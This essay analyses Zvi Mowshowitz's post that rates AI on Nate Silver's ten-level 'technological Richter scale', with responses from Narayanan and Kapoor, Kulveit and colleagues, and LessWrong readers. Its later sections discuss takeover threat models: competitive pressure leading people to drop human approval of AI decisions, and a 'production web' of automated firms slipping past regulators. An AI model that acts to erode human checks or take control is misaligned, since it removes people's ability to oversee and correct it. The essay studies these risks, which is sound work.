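# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI and the Technological Richter Scale"

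## The post and the scale it borrows

*AI and the Technological Richter Scale* is an essay that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published in September 2024 on his Substack newsletter and on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the risks of AI. Mowshowitz takes a ten-level scale for the impact of inventions from a book by Nate Silver, disputes a few of Silver's scores, and then rates artificial intelligence. He thinks AI will reach at least an 8, the level of electricity. If it gets substantially better, he thinks it will reach a 10, the level of an event that opens a new epoch.

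Silver is a statistician who made a living playing online poker before he became known for his election forecasts at FiveThirtyEight, the website he founded. His book *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* (2024) is about gamblers, investors, start-up founders and other people who think in probabilities and take risks on purpose. Silver calls them the River and contrasts them with the Village, his name for the people who staff government, much of the media and parts of academia. ABC News' *Book Review* summarises the thesis as the claim that people are generally too averse to risk. The scale appears about four-fifths of the way through, in the last part of the book, which discusses AI and the possibility that it could wipe out humanity.

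Mowshowitz is a Riverian himself and a sympathetic reader of Silver's book. Magic.gg's *Class of 2007* lists him in the Hall of Fame of the card game Magic: The Gathering and records his professional tournament win in Tokyo in 2001. He later bet on sports, until Congress upended that business with a provision slipped into an unrelated security bill. The same provision ended Silver's poker career. Silver interviewed him for the book but did not quote him. Mowshowitz was already writing a long review, but he thought the scale useful enough to stand alone and wanted "a reference post for it". In the first part of the review, *Book Review: On the Edge*, he praised the scale for showing how many disagreements about the danger of AI are really disagreements about how capable it will become.

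### The ten levels

Silver runs quickly through the bottom of the scale and slows down near the top.

| Level | What earns the score | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed idea | A thought in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that its inventor uses but never spreads | A better way to brine a chicken, known to one family |
| 3 | A first trace in the official record | A patent or a prototype |
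| 4 | Somebody pays for it | A first commercial sale, or a sale of the rights |
| 5 | Commercial success and importance within a category | Cool Ranch Doritos; the leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Disruption in one field, with ripples beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0); the microwave oven; the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7s); social media (high 7s) |
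| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A new epoch for humanity and for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position; other forms of a "technological singularity" |

Mowshowitz quibbles that it seems odd to rank credit cards below social media and only just above the VCR, or to place the Post-it note as high as 6. He also wonders whether Silver should have compressed the lower levels to leave more room at the top. That worry is reasonable, because the lower half of the scale only gets as far as a brand of windshield wipers, while the last three levels have to cover everything from electricity to the end of human dominance.

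Level 10 is also the only upper level without a past invention as an example. Silver explains it using the Holocene, the geological epoch covering roughly the last twelve thousand years, which he defines by humans becoming the dominant species and reshaping the Earth. (This definition is Silver's own; geologists date the Holocene from the warming at the end of the last ice age.) By that standard, agriculture arguably deserves a 10, but Silver gives it a 9. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay that uses the scale to describe a possible future with AI, instead gives the emergence of humans as the only earlier 10. This keeps agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb below 10, but the emergence of humans was not an invention.

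### Tenfold steps

The first of two properties Silver takes from the earthquake scale is that it is logarithmic, with each level standing for ten times the impact of the level below. The ratio of impact between two scores is 10 raised to the difference between them, so a 10 has 100 times the impact of an 8 and about 32 times the impact of an 8.5. A small gap in scores can therefore be a large disagreement, as when two people say that they "only" disagree about whether AI is an 8 or a 10.

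The second property is rarity. Magnitude 6 earthquakes happen about ten times as often as magnitude 7s, and Silver supposes that inventions follow the same pattern. He describes a 6 as a candidate for technology of the year, a 7 for the decade and an 8 for the century. At that rate, a 9 would come about every thousand years and a 10 about every ten thousand. That is close to his description of a handful or two of 9s in all of history and one 10, an epoch that began twelve thousand years ago.

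Silver's own examples suggest some caution about taking the tenfold step literally. If the Post-it note is a 6.0 and electricity an 8.0, then a hundred inventions on the level of the Post-it note would together match electricity. By the same arithmetic, ten thousand snacks as successful as Cool Ranch Doritos would match agriculture. These equivalences are hard to believe. Silver's ordering is plausible, but he seems to have chosen the examples by feel, and the real distances between them are probably much larger than the numbers imply.

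Silver writes that the physicist Charles Richter created the earthquake scale in 1935 to quantify the energy that earthquakes release, and that a magnitude 7 is ten times as powerful as a 6. The date is right, but the scale works a little differently. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity* that Richter used the amplitude of the waves recorded by a seismograph, corrected for distance. His original definition covered only Californian earthquakes within 600 kilometres of one particular type of instrument. Each step on the scale is a tenfold increase in amplitude and about a 32-fold increase in energy.

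So "ten times" is correct for ground motion but wrong for energy. If Silver had copied the energy version, a 10 would have 1,000 times the impact of an 8 and about 180 times that of an 8.5. He is free to define his own scale with steps of ten, and Mowshowitz follows him, but readers who know about earthquakes might misjudge how much the biggest events matter compared with all the rest. On Silver's scale, impact rises tenfold and frequency falls tenfold at each level, so every level contributes the same total impact. Ten 7s arrive for each 8, and together they equal it. With earthquakes, the frequent small and moderate ones together release much less energy than a single great one, according to the USGS.

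High magnitudes are rare for earthquakes, as they are on Silver's scale. Minnesota State's *Magnitude and Intensity*, a chapter of a geology textbook, counts seven earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in 2017, compared with millions of tiny ones. A magnitude 10 is as hypothetical in seismology as it is in Silver's book. The USGS estimates that it would take a fault about 14,000 kilometres long, slipping by 30 metres on average.

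### Blockchain and the microwave oven

The hard cases are in the middle of the scale, where no invention is obviously in a class of its own. Silver puts blockchain in the 7s. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single institution has to vouch for it, and it underlies Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Mowshowitz rejects this placement. He argues that credit cards and mobile phones are reasonable 7s, and perhaps even 8s, but that blockchain does not belong with them. He thinks it has mattered less than the microwave oven, which Silver scores at 6.

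Mowshowitz first cites Twitter polls in which he matched blockchain against various 6s. It lost so heavily that he moved it down to "at best a low 6". Microwaves then lost just as clearly to the real 7s, and electricity beat the internet, cars and air conditioning. He also compares dollar values. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated for him that the microwave had already saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, and he would multiply that several times over for its other benefits. All cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion, which he considers badly inflated, partly because many coins hardly trade. He also estimates that about a fifth of all bitcoins are probably out of anyone's reach, including those of Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, whom he presumes dead.

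The dollar figures support the ranking less than they appear to. On a logarithmic scale, $4.5 trillion and $2 trillion differ by only about a third of a level. Mowshowitz needs a multiplier of four or five for the other benefits before the gap reaches a full level, and he does not say where it would come from. The two sums also measure different things. The first is a benefit that users have already had, while the second is the price of an asset, which depends on what buyers hope it will be worth later. A fair comparison would set the time microwaves have saved against whatever blockchains have so far done for their users. That would very likely favour the microwave even more, so Mowshowitz is probably right about the ranking, although his numbers don't establish it.

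One reader on LessWrong objected on different grounds, arguing that blockchains are a social technology, useless until nearly everyone has one. The reader expects them to have no impact until most people who matter economically can hold a cryptographic key and use it easily and cheaply, and a great deal after that. Even then, the reader argues, the market value of the coins would be a poor guide to that impact, because blockchains produce information that others can verify, and the people who create information seldom collect most of its value. The reader compares blockchains to the printing press, which the reader says existed in Asia for a thousand years with little cultural effect. That is unfair to Chinese printing, which spread Buddhist scripture and textbooks for the civil service examinations long before Gutenberg. Still, the reader makes a good general point, which is that when an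 information technology starts to matter can depend on conditions that have little to do with the technology. But the reader gives no reason to think that the conditions for blockchain will ever arrive.

Another reader liked the polls and proposed a permanent leaderboard of technologies with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. People would vote on pairs of technologies, and each technology would gain or lose points depending on which ones it beat. In the standard version, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about 91 per cent of the time. Such a board would order technologies more finely than ten levels can, but it wouldn't measure how far apart they are in impact. If every voter thought cars had mattered slightly more than air conditioning, cars would win every vote between the two and pull far ahead in the ratings. Mowshowitz's polls have the same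 limitation. A landslide against blockchain is evidence that his followers agree with each other (and people who follow him on Twitter may well share his views on cryptocurrency), but it doesn't show whether blockchain is half a level or two levels below the microwave.

The main weakness behind all this is that the scale has no unit of impact. Earthquake magnitude has no physical unit either, as the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network explains in *Magnitude and Intensity*, but seismologists have an instrument that measures how much the ground moves. They can pick one earthquake as a reference and call it magnitude 1, and an earthquake that moves the ground ten times as much at the same distance is then a 2. Silver has reference cases but no instrument to compare their impact. He could count money, hours saved, lives, or changes in who holds power, and different choices would reorder the list.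 A score is therefore a judgement that one invention resembles, say, the 7s more than the 6s. Two careful people can easily differ by half a level, which is a factor of about three.

### Impact so far and impact in the end

Some of these disputes are more about timing than measurement. A technology's realised impact is the effect it has had by a given date, and its eventual impact is the effect it will have had once it is widespread and fully used. The difference matters little for the wheel now, but it can make up most of a young technology's score. Electricity had lit only a few city districts by 1885, so anyone who scored it on its results to date would have placed it far below 8. The dispute over blockchain is partly about timing, since Mowshowitz relies on what it has done so far and his critic on what it would do if fully adopted.

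Silver's levels mix realised impact with eventual impact. The first four describe how far an idea has developed, from a thought to a prototype to a first sale. Great inventions pass through these stages too, so the telephone was once a 3 for realised impact but never for eventual impact.

Silver admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case for a 9, because their effect on daily life is hard to see for anyone living under the protection of a nuclear power. He includes them on grounds of expected value, weighing each possible outcome by its probability, because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. A LessWrong reader doubted that they still have any effect, and asked whether any conflict of the past quarter-century would have gone differently if aliens had taken away our ability to use nuclear weapons on 1 January 2000.

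Nuclear deterrence has plausibly mattered at least once since 2000. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies sent weapons but kept their own troops out of the fighting, and their leaders cited the fear of nuclear war as one reason. The thought experiment also leaves out the Cold War. Even a reader who thinks deterrence has had no effect since 2000 need not lower Silver's score, because Silver counts a catastrophe that might have happened and still could. A small chance of killing everyone can outweigh decades without visible effects. Whether a scale of impact should include events that may never happen is a separate question, which Silver settles in one sentence.

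Mowshowitz's scores for AI are forecasts of its eventual impact. He concedes that, as of 2024, AI had not yet done as much as the technologies at level 7, but says it will inevitably get there if civilisation carries on more or less normally. Pointing out how little AI had changed the world by the time he wrote therefore does not refute his scores.

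## Why Mowshowitz puts AI at 8 or at 10

Mowshowitz scores AI at 8 or a little more if progress stalls, and at least 10 if it continues. He can hardly imagine a future in which AI reaches 9 and stays there.

### Four premises

His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Even if the models see no major improvement, AI will reach 8.0.
2. With the improvements he is very confident of, it will reach about 8.5.
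3. Any substantial advance beyond GPT-5-level models, the generation after GPT-4, takes AI at least into the 9s.
4. An AI in the 9s probably is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than any human, or else it can help people build one. Either would be at least a 10.

Mowshowitz gives scores of 8.0 and 8.5 to a future he calls "only internet big". In that future, GPT-5-level models are about as good as AI gets, and they do nothing dramatically better than the models of 2024. People spend a long time getting the most out of them. Engineers distil the large models by training smaller, cheaper ones to imitate them, and costs fall by at least another factor of ten. Developers write better prompts and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and gives it tasks. Everyone else works the models into their jobs and institutions.

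It is strange to call an 8.5 a fizzle. The internet is an 8 on Silver's scale, so an 8.5 would matter about three times as much. By Silver's rule of thumb, something that big comes along about once in three hundred years.

Mowshowitz regards the 8.0 as already certain, but he offers little evidence for it, and many of his readers disagreed. He asked on Twitter how advanced the leading models would have to become before AI was at least as big as the internet. Only 45 per cent agreed with him that GPT-5-level models would be enough.

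The poll shows that even the low end of his forecast was controversial among his followers, who are probably more impressed by AI than the general public is. It doesn't establish who is right, because the models didn't exist yet and the voters were self-selected. The other 55 per cent also weren't necessarily sceptics. He asked how good the models would have to be, so a voter could think that GPT-5-level models would be a 7 and that their successors would take over the world. Some voters may also have pictured the models as they would be on release, whereas he meant models that had spent years getting cheaper and spreading.

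### The missing 9

Mowshowitz thinks AI could stop at 9 only through "some miracle of physics". He asks how it could get that far and not reach 10 soon afterwards.

Earlier 9s have stayed at 9. The printing press, for example, has been in Europe for more than five centuries without becoming a 10. AI is presumably different because an AI that is good enough at research could help design a better AI, whereas a press can't design anything. Mowshowitz doesn't spell this out, but he relies on something like it when he mentions an AGI (an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do) that would enable people to build an ASI.

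Still, a lasting 9 is easier to imagine than he suggests. Silver's levels measure impact on society, but Mowshowitz uses them here as if they measured intelligence. Suppose that AI never gets better than a good professional, but becomes so cheap that everyone on Earth has a competent doctor and a competent lawyer. Over a century, that might well matter as much as the printing press did, even without superintelligence. To rule this out, he would have to show that an AI so good at medicine and law would also be good enough at AI research to produce something much better than itself, and that a shortage of chips or electricity wouldn't hold it back. Perhaps that is what would happen. But he writes that a 9 "probably" leads to ASI, which seems at odds with calling the whole inference "mind-numbingly obvious".

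Mowshowitz also thinks that creating things smarter than ourselves would be a 10 even if humans stayed in charge and got everything they hoped for, because it would change more than agriculture or fire did. Some readers of Silver might not count that case as a 10, since Silver's main example is AI taking control from humans. Mowshowitz uses the rating for the size of the change, whether the result is good or bad. He adds that one could call it an 11.0, since it would alter the destiny of the universe and not only of the Earth, though Silver's scale has no 11 and Mowshowitz's argument doesn't need one.

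Second Thoughts defines a 10 differently. Its "Richter 10.0 AI" has to match people at practically everything, including judgement and taste, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent. It also has to come with robots that are nearly as good as people at physical work, and with advances in materials and manufacturing, so clever software alone would not be a 10. Mowshowitz could reply that a superintelligence would soon supply the robots and the factories. That is plausible, but it is a further step, and building factories takes time.

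### Thirty-four arguments

Mowshowitz lists 34 arguments against transformational AI, his term for AI that reaches level 10. He doesn't group them under headings, but most are of six kinds.

| Family | Examples from his list |
|---|---|
| Limits to progress | AI is near the top of an S-curve; an AI can't be more intelligent than its training data |
| Intelligence matters little | Everything has already been invented; people won't let AI affect the physical world |
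| Humans are special | Humans have bodies; people will only ever trust other people |
| Hype | There is a lot of hype about AI, so it is all fake |
| It sounds absurd | Such an AI sounds like science fiction, so we can ignore it |
| We will not build it | Humanity will agree to stop, because we aren't that stupid |

The argument he takes most seriously is that AI progress may follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. AI companies had relied on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more computing power and data. He concedes that these laws could break, and that AI could get more expensive faster than it makes everything else easier. The companies said they saw no sign of this, which he thinks proves nothing. He expected to learn a lot from the first GPT-5-level models, or if nobody managed to build one for long enough.

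He thinks events have already refuted some of the others. People say they want to deal with humans, but he thinks they have already shown that they give this up when it is inconvenient. He also once found it plausible that humanity would decline to build a level-10 AI because it didn't want the consequences. By 2024 he had little hope of that, though he still wanted people to consider postponing such an AI.

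Mowshowitz is most dismissive of what he calls "Intelligence Denialism", the view that something much smarter than a human couldn't do anything very important, or that intelligence is an incoherent idea. He thinks something that smart could obviously make money, manipulate people and invent new techniques. He says many arguments for Intelligence Denialism "accidentally disprove humans, or human civilization". If intelligence mattered so little, it would be hard to explain how humans came to dominate the planet.

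Mowshowitz responds to the claim that real intelligence needs a body by saying that engineers could give it one. He answers the worry that an AI without a body couldn't act by pointing out that it could pay people to act for it. This is a good reply, since plenty of powerful people already get things built by having others do the work. When the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says "AI is just math", Mowshowitz replies that the universe is too, and so are you and me. A simpler reply would do, because the software that guides a missile is also just maths and the missile is still dangerous.

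These replies work well against slogans, but the list may be unfair to the people who disagree with him. Mowshowitz admits that many of the arguments are hard to state without setting up a straw man, and he says he made a sincere attempt. Still, he names almost nobody who holds them, and he lists the arguments that give him pause alongside an insult about somebody's stupid face. Cutting an argument to one line also removes its evidence, which is often the interesting part.

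### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest published case for AI staying near level 8. The Knight First Amendment Institute released it seven months after Mowshowitz's post. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use Silver's scale, but they compare AI to electricity and the internet, both of which Silver puts at 8.

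Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four parts. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people decide to use the products, and then firms, laws and habits slowly change to suit them. They call the last part diffusion, and a technology's impact depends on it. There is a separate limit on how fast each part can happen, so a sudden improvement in the models doesn't produce a sudden change in the economy.

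Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence is electrification. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and found new ways to hire, train and organise workers. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

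Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect diffusion to be even slower. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals that have seen a failure like this have good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

None of the 34 one-liners captures this argument. The post comes closest in a passing remark about obstacles that couldn't constrain AI "over the medium term", but Narayanan and Kapoor have considerable evidence that such obstacles can last for decades. Mowshowitz thinks AI would stay near level 8 only if the models stopped improving, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think its impact can stay gradual even while the models improve rapidly. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal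 Technology, they wrote that readers who had warmed to their view after a disappointing GPT-5 had probably misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either.

Slow diffusion alone would not keep AI at 8, however, because it delays a technology's impact without necessarily reducing it. Electricity took forty years to transform factories and is still an 8. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread, and Silver gives it a 9. If AI will one day do nearly everything people do, it could be a 10 despite spreading slowly.

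Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a second argument, which is that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people get power from their tools. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful. This is a decent answer to the charge that their reasoning disproves human civilisation, because it explains civilisation by accumulated knowledge and technology. They argue that people who use AI will keep up with AI in most areas, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling it. They find superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. Mowshowitz would no doubt call this Intelligence Denialism, but it comes with a testable prediction. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading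 people to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting lead for AI would refute the prediction.

The weak point is the assumption that people stay involved because they add something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a human has to approve every decision, the human tends to start approving without checking, or a less careful competitor wins. Mowshowitz says something very similar about inconvenient humans. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on lighter controls, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, and on badly controlled AI being bad for business. They give the example of self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber. But while regulators were able to revoke Cruise's licence, it is less clear that anyone could do the same to an AI that a government or a whole industry had come to depend on.

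It is also doubtful that Narayanan and Kapoor's view amounts to an 8. They say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, and they don't claim progress will stop there. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan's comments as predicting a gradual path over the next few decades to AGI, or something very like it, that could replace humans in much of what they do. If so, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that diffusion is slow but still expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Both readings put AI well above electricity on Silver's scale. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case that AI will look like an 8 for decades, but their case that it will never be more than an 8 is much weaker, and they don't quite make it.

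A reader of Mowshowitz's Substack noticed that the list also omits the argument that transformational AI will happen, but not in this century, or not in our lifetimes. The reader admits that the delay sounds unimportant in the long run, but says people mostly care about what affects their own lives, not those of their distant descendants. This position is respectable, and it accepts that AI will eventually be a 10. Mowshowitz's four premises contain no dates, so someone could accept them all and still see no reason to hurry. That person would need to explain what will take so long, and slow diffusion is the obvious candidate.

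### How obvious is the step to 10?

Many informed people reject the step to 10, which would be odd if it were as obvious as Mowshowitz says. Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, offer an explanation in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that such disputes are mostly about how to read the history of technology, and only secondarily about the technology. They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics. Anyone in either camp has to answer three questions that Fisher and Severini think science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

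Mowshowitz lists many answers to the questions about intelligence and the pace of innovation, but almost none to the question of how far ahead to predict. The Substack reader's argument is about that last question.

They describe a long dispute that shows how hard it is to use the S-curve argument in either direction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that each technology follows an S-curve, but that new technologies keep taking over from old ones, so progress as a whole is exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, replies that the whole is an S-curve too and that we are somewhere in the middle of it. Kurzweil thinks they disagree only about when the curves will flatten. It is hard to tell from the data who is right, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. On the standard logistic curve, something that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing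 at nine-tenths of its initial percentage rate. Modis has also predicted too low a ceiling before. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising.

They also cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so the same effort yields fewer new ideas over time. This matters for the missing 9 because an AI that could do research would add an enormous amount of effort, which might outweigh the decline. But if the decline happens because researchers use up the easier ideas first, faster research would also use them up faster. Whether a 9 turns into a 10 depends on which effect is larger, and that is not obvious.

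Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, since they have to show that machine intelligence is possible, that history is a good guide over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is too harsh on Mowshowitz. He says what would follow if AI makes further substantial progress, and he allows that progress might stall. He doesn't need exponential growth, because steady improvement would also eventually get past GPT-5-level models. He also doesn't need to show that a machine is *really* intelligent, because if it invents things faster than people can, its impact will be the same either way.

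Mowshowitz does have to show that better models lead to a much larger impact, and that AI can do enough of the work of improving AI to take it past 9. He argues for neither claim at length. The second matters most, and his opponents Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, and a better design won't remove them. But in a footnote to their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

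## Whether a level-10 AI would go well, and what readers objected

Mowshowitz complains that people keep confusing how big AI will be with whether the result will be good. Most of the sensible arguments he hears for AI turning out fine are arguments that it won't reach 10, not that a 10 would go well. He would like people who expect an 8 to say so and, if it's true, to add that they would be very worried about a 9 or more.

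The distinction matters because people can arrive at the same overall risk for opposite reasons. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of reaching level 10 and that a level-10 AI would go badly 80 per cent of the time. Another thinks the chance of reaching level 10 is 80 per cent, but that it would go badly only 10 per cent of the time. Assuming that only a level-10 AI can go badly, both put the risk of disaster at 8 per cent. But if both became convinced that AI would reach level 10, the first person's estimate would rise to 80 per cent and the second's to only 10 per cent.

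Doubting that AI will reach a 10 is little comfort unless the doubt is very strong. If each step on the scale really is tenfold, a 10 has a hundred times the impact of an 8. For someone who gives a 10 a one-in-twenty chance and otherwise expects an 8, the possible 10 then contributes more than five times as much to the expected impact as the likely 8.

### Odds at each level

Silver's book has a chart of how good or bad the outcome might be at each of the upper levels. Mowshowitz is more hopeful than Silver if AI's impact stays small and less hopeful if it doesn't.

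| Where AI stops | Mowshowitz's odds | Compared with Silver |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Over 90% that the result is at least substantially good | More hopeful |
| 8 | Over 70% for the best outcomes on the chart | More hopeful |
| 9 | Accepts Silver's spread as reasonable | The same |
| 10 | No figure, but "definitely against us" | Less hopeful than Silver's 50/50 |

The odds at level 7 are hypothetical, since Mowshowitz thinks AI will pass that level whatever happens. At level 8, his one worry is that AI might enable a highly disruptive technology that nobody can defend against. He agrees with Silver about level 9, but this matters little because he can barely imagine AI stopping there.

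Mowshowitz agrees with Silver that a level-10 AI would turn out either very good or very bad. Whenever he imagines people surviving one, at least one thing, and usually several, has gone much better than he expects. He thinks we are "still drawing live", a poker phrase for a hand that can still win with the right card, but he attributes a large part of that hope to the chance that he is wrong about something important.

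### Phase 2

Mowshowitz argues that once people build AIs that are smarter, cheaper and more efficient than they are, anyone who lets these AIs make decisions will do better than a rival who doesn't. People who hold out will lose their jobs, companies will lose their customers, and countries will lose power to other countries. So nearly everyone will hand over more and more decisions, to more and more ruthless AIs, until the AIs control the future. He expects this to end badly for humanity, probably with few or no survivors before long.

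Mowshowitz's argument doesn't require an AI to rebel or take a "sharp left turn", which is some AI safety writers' name for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its alignment doesn't keep up with. He thinks alignment is probably very difficult, but he is less pessimistic about it than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Even if engineers solved alignment and every AI did what its owner wanted, the problem Mowshowitz calls Phase 2 would remain.

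Two shipping companies might each have a person approve every contract their AIs negotiate. If one company drops the approvals, it can close deals in seconds and start taking the other's customers, so the other drops its approvals too. Their market shares end up roughly where they began, but now nobody is checking the contracts. Both AIs have done exactly as they were told, and neither company could have kept its approvals without losing business. Mowshowitz says it "seems hard" to find a remedy that people could all agree on and that wouldn't destroy what they wanted to protect.

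Mowshowitz spends only a few paragraphs on this, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a much fuller version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, people lose this leverage. They compare the result to states that live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

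They also explain why the obvious remedies might fail. If wages collapse, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes, so it could ignore them more easily. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. And a country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to keep its people in charge may fall behind countries that don't.

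Kulveit and colleagues say that all this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. But they also assume that machines eventually outcompete humans in almost every role, which is far beyond Mowshowitz's "only internet big". They are probably describing a gradual route to a 10, so their argument doesn't undermine his optimism about level 8.

The last step of the argument, from losing control to dying, is less secure than the others, and Mowshowitz says little about it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder case, in which people stay rich but have little say, from one in which AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Many people might be quite happy in the milder case, at least for a while, but whether it counts as a good 10 depends on how much one values being in charge.

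### Thirteen reasons for optimism

Mowshowitz sorts the arguments that a 10 would turn out fine into thirteen classes:

1. Human extinction is fine, for instance because AIs have value in themselves or will carry on our values.
2. AIs will use an advanced decision theory, which might lead them to cooperate.
3. Moral facts will guide AIs, or alignment will be fully robust, or roughly good alignment will be good enough.
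4. A single benevolent power will end up in charge.
5. Coordination is hard, so AIs won't manage to unite against us.
6. Coordination is easy, so AIs or people will do it far better than people ever have.
7. We have to gamble, given the alternatives, so we should act as if things will be fine.
8. A good outcome feels plausible, or happens in science fiction, or humans will keep some comparative advantage.
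9. Things generally work out, and people muddle through.
10. Good outcomes are so cheap that AIs will allow them.
11. The default is good, and this particular disaster won't happen.
12. The future is uncertain, so we can dismiss the worry.
13. Important people aren't worried, or the people who worry are bad.

Mowshowitz lists the argument that extinction is fine first because he regards it as a disagreement about values, and he thinks it has had real consequences. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that people who didn't mind human extinction would build AGI first. The other arguments run roughly from better to worse, with a sharp drop after the argument that we have to gamble. Mowshowitz says a remarkable share of the arguments he hears are either that extinction is fine or one of the last three.

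Mowshowitz doesn't defend this ranking. He had tried several times to write a proper taxonomy, but it was getting too long for the post, so he settled for a sketch, which is rough in places. Comparative advantage shouldn't share an entry with science fiction, because it is a standard idea in economics that explains why two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. However, it doesn't guarantee that humans will earn enough to buy food. The argument that coordination is hard also has a drawback that he doesn't mention. If AIs can't unite because each gains by breaking ranks, people will probably have the same trouble when they try to stop a race.

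He has more respect for the view that engineers can solve alignment in time with enough investment, but he complains that most people who hold it never go on to consider Phase 2.

### Is there a default?

A LessWrong reader objected that Mowshowitz had picked the wrong default outcome, or at least a weak one. The reader argued that if people have very capable AIs that do what they want, as Mowshowitz assumes, one could equally say that by default everyone gains almost unlimited cheap mental labour, creating a world of abundance. The reader didn't think either default was strong, and asked who exactly would be competing, and for what.

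The reader illustrates this with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI management software, and those that don't fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with each other, in digital currencies and out of reach of regulators. They keep producing until they have used up the farmland and drinking water that people need. Kulveit and colleagues cite a version of this story by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell as a close match for their own.

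The reader then asks why nobody stops it. Regulators would have capable AIs too, and could use them to see where the web was heading. A politician could ask an AI whether this process would kill everyone in twenty years, and campaign on the answer. Police could arrest people who did business with rogue systems. The leading AI projects might band together before any race began. Somebody might have built off switches. Failing all that, the web might set aside a small share of its resources to keep its human overseers content. The reader adds that AI regulation has already gone further than pessimists predicted.

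The reader calls these seven points more or less independent, and gives each at least a 1 per cent chance. If each had a 1 per cent chance of saving us by itself, there would be only about a 7 per cent chance that at least one did. At 10 per cent each, it would be just over half. The points are probably not independent either, since a web of companies that had captured the government would have neutralised both the regulators and the police. The list doesn't show that we would be safe, and the reader doesn't say it does, but it does show how much Mowshowitz leaves out when he says that losing control is "simply what happens under competition".

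The reader also suspects that the argument from competition could explain almost anything, and says that someone using it in 1830 would have confidently predicted that wages would never rise. The example is a good warning against overconfidence, but it is a weaker precedent than it looks, because factory owners in 1830 needed workers, and workers could strike. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could end that need.

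Jedlička (2026) supports the reader's view in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that their society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies notice what is happening, organise and fight back. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might not manage it. Jedlička's view is not altogether reassuring either, because he expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict. His futures are more varied than theirs, but not necessarily safer.

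Mowshowitz's post already contains a reply, since the reader seems to be using the eleventh argument on his list, in which someone refutes one bad scenario and concludes that all will be well. The reader anticipated this and answered that the reply assumes the default in dispute. That seems right, because if neither side has established a default, refuting scenarios is a reasonable way to find out how robust the danger is. The post doesn't explain why AI advice would fail to help governments coordinate, and nobody answered the reader in the LessWrong thread. The closest anyone came was someone else's remark that many people quietly assume the government, or God, wouldn't let things get that bad, and that such people have never lived through a war at home.

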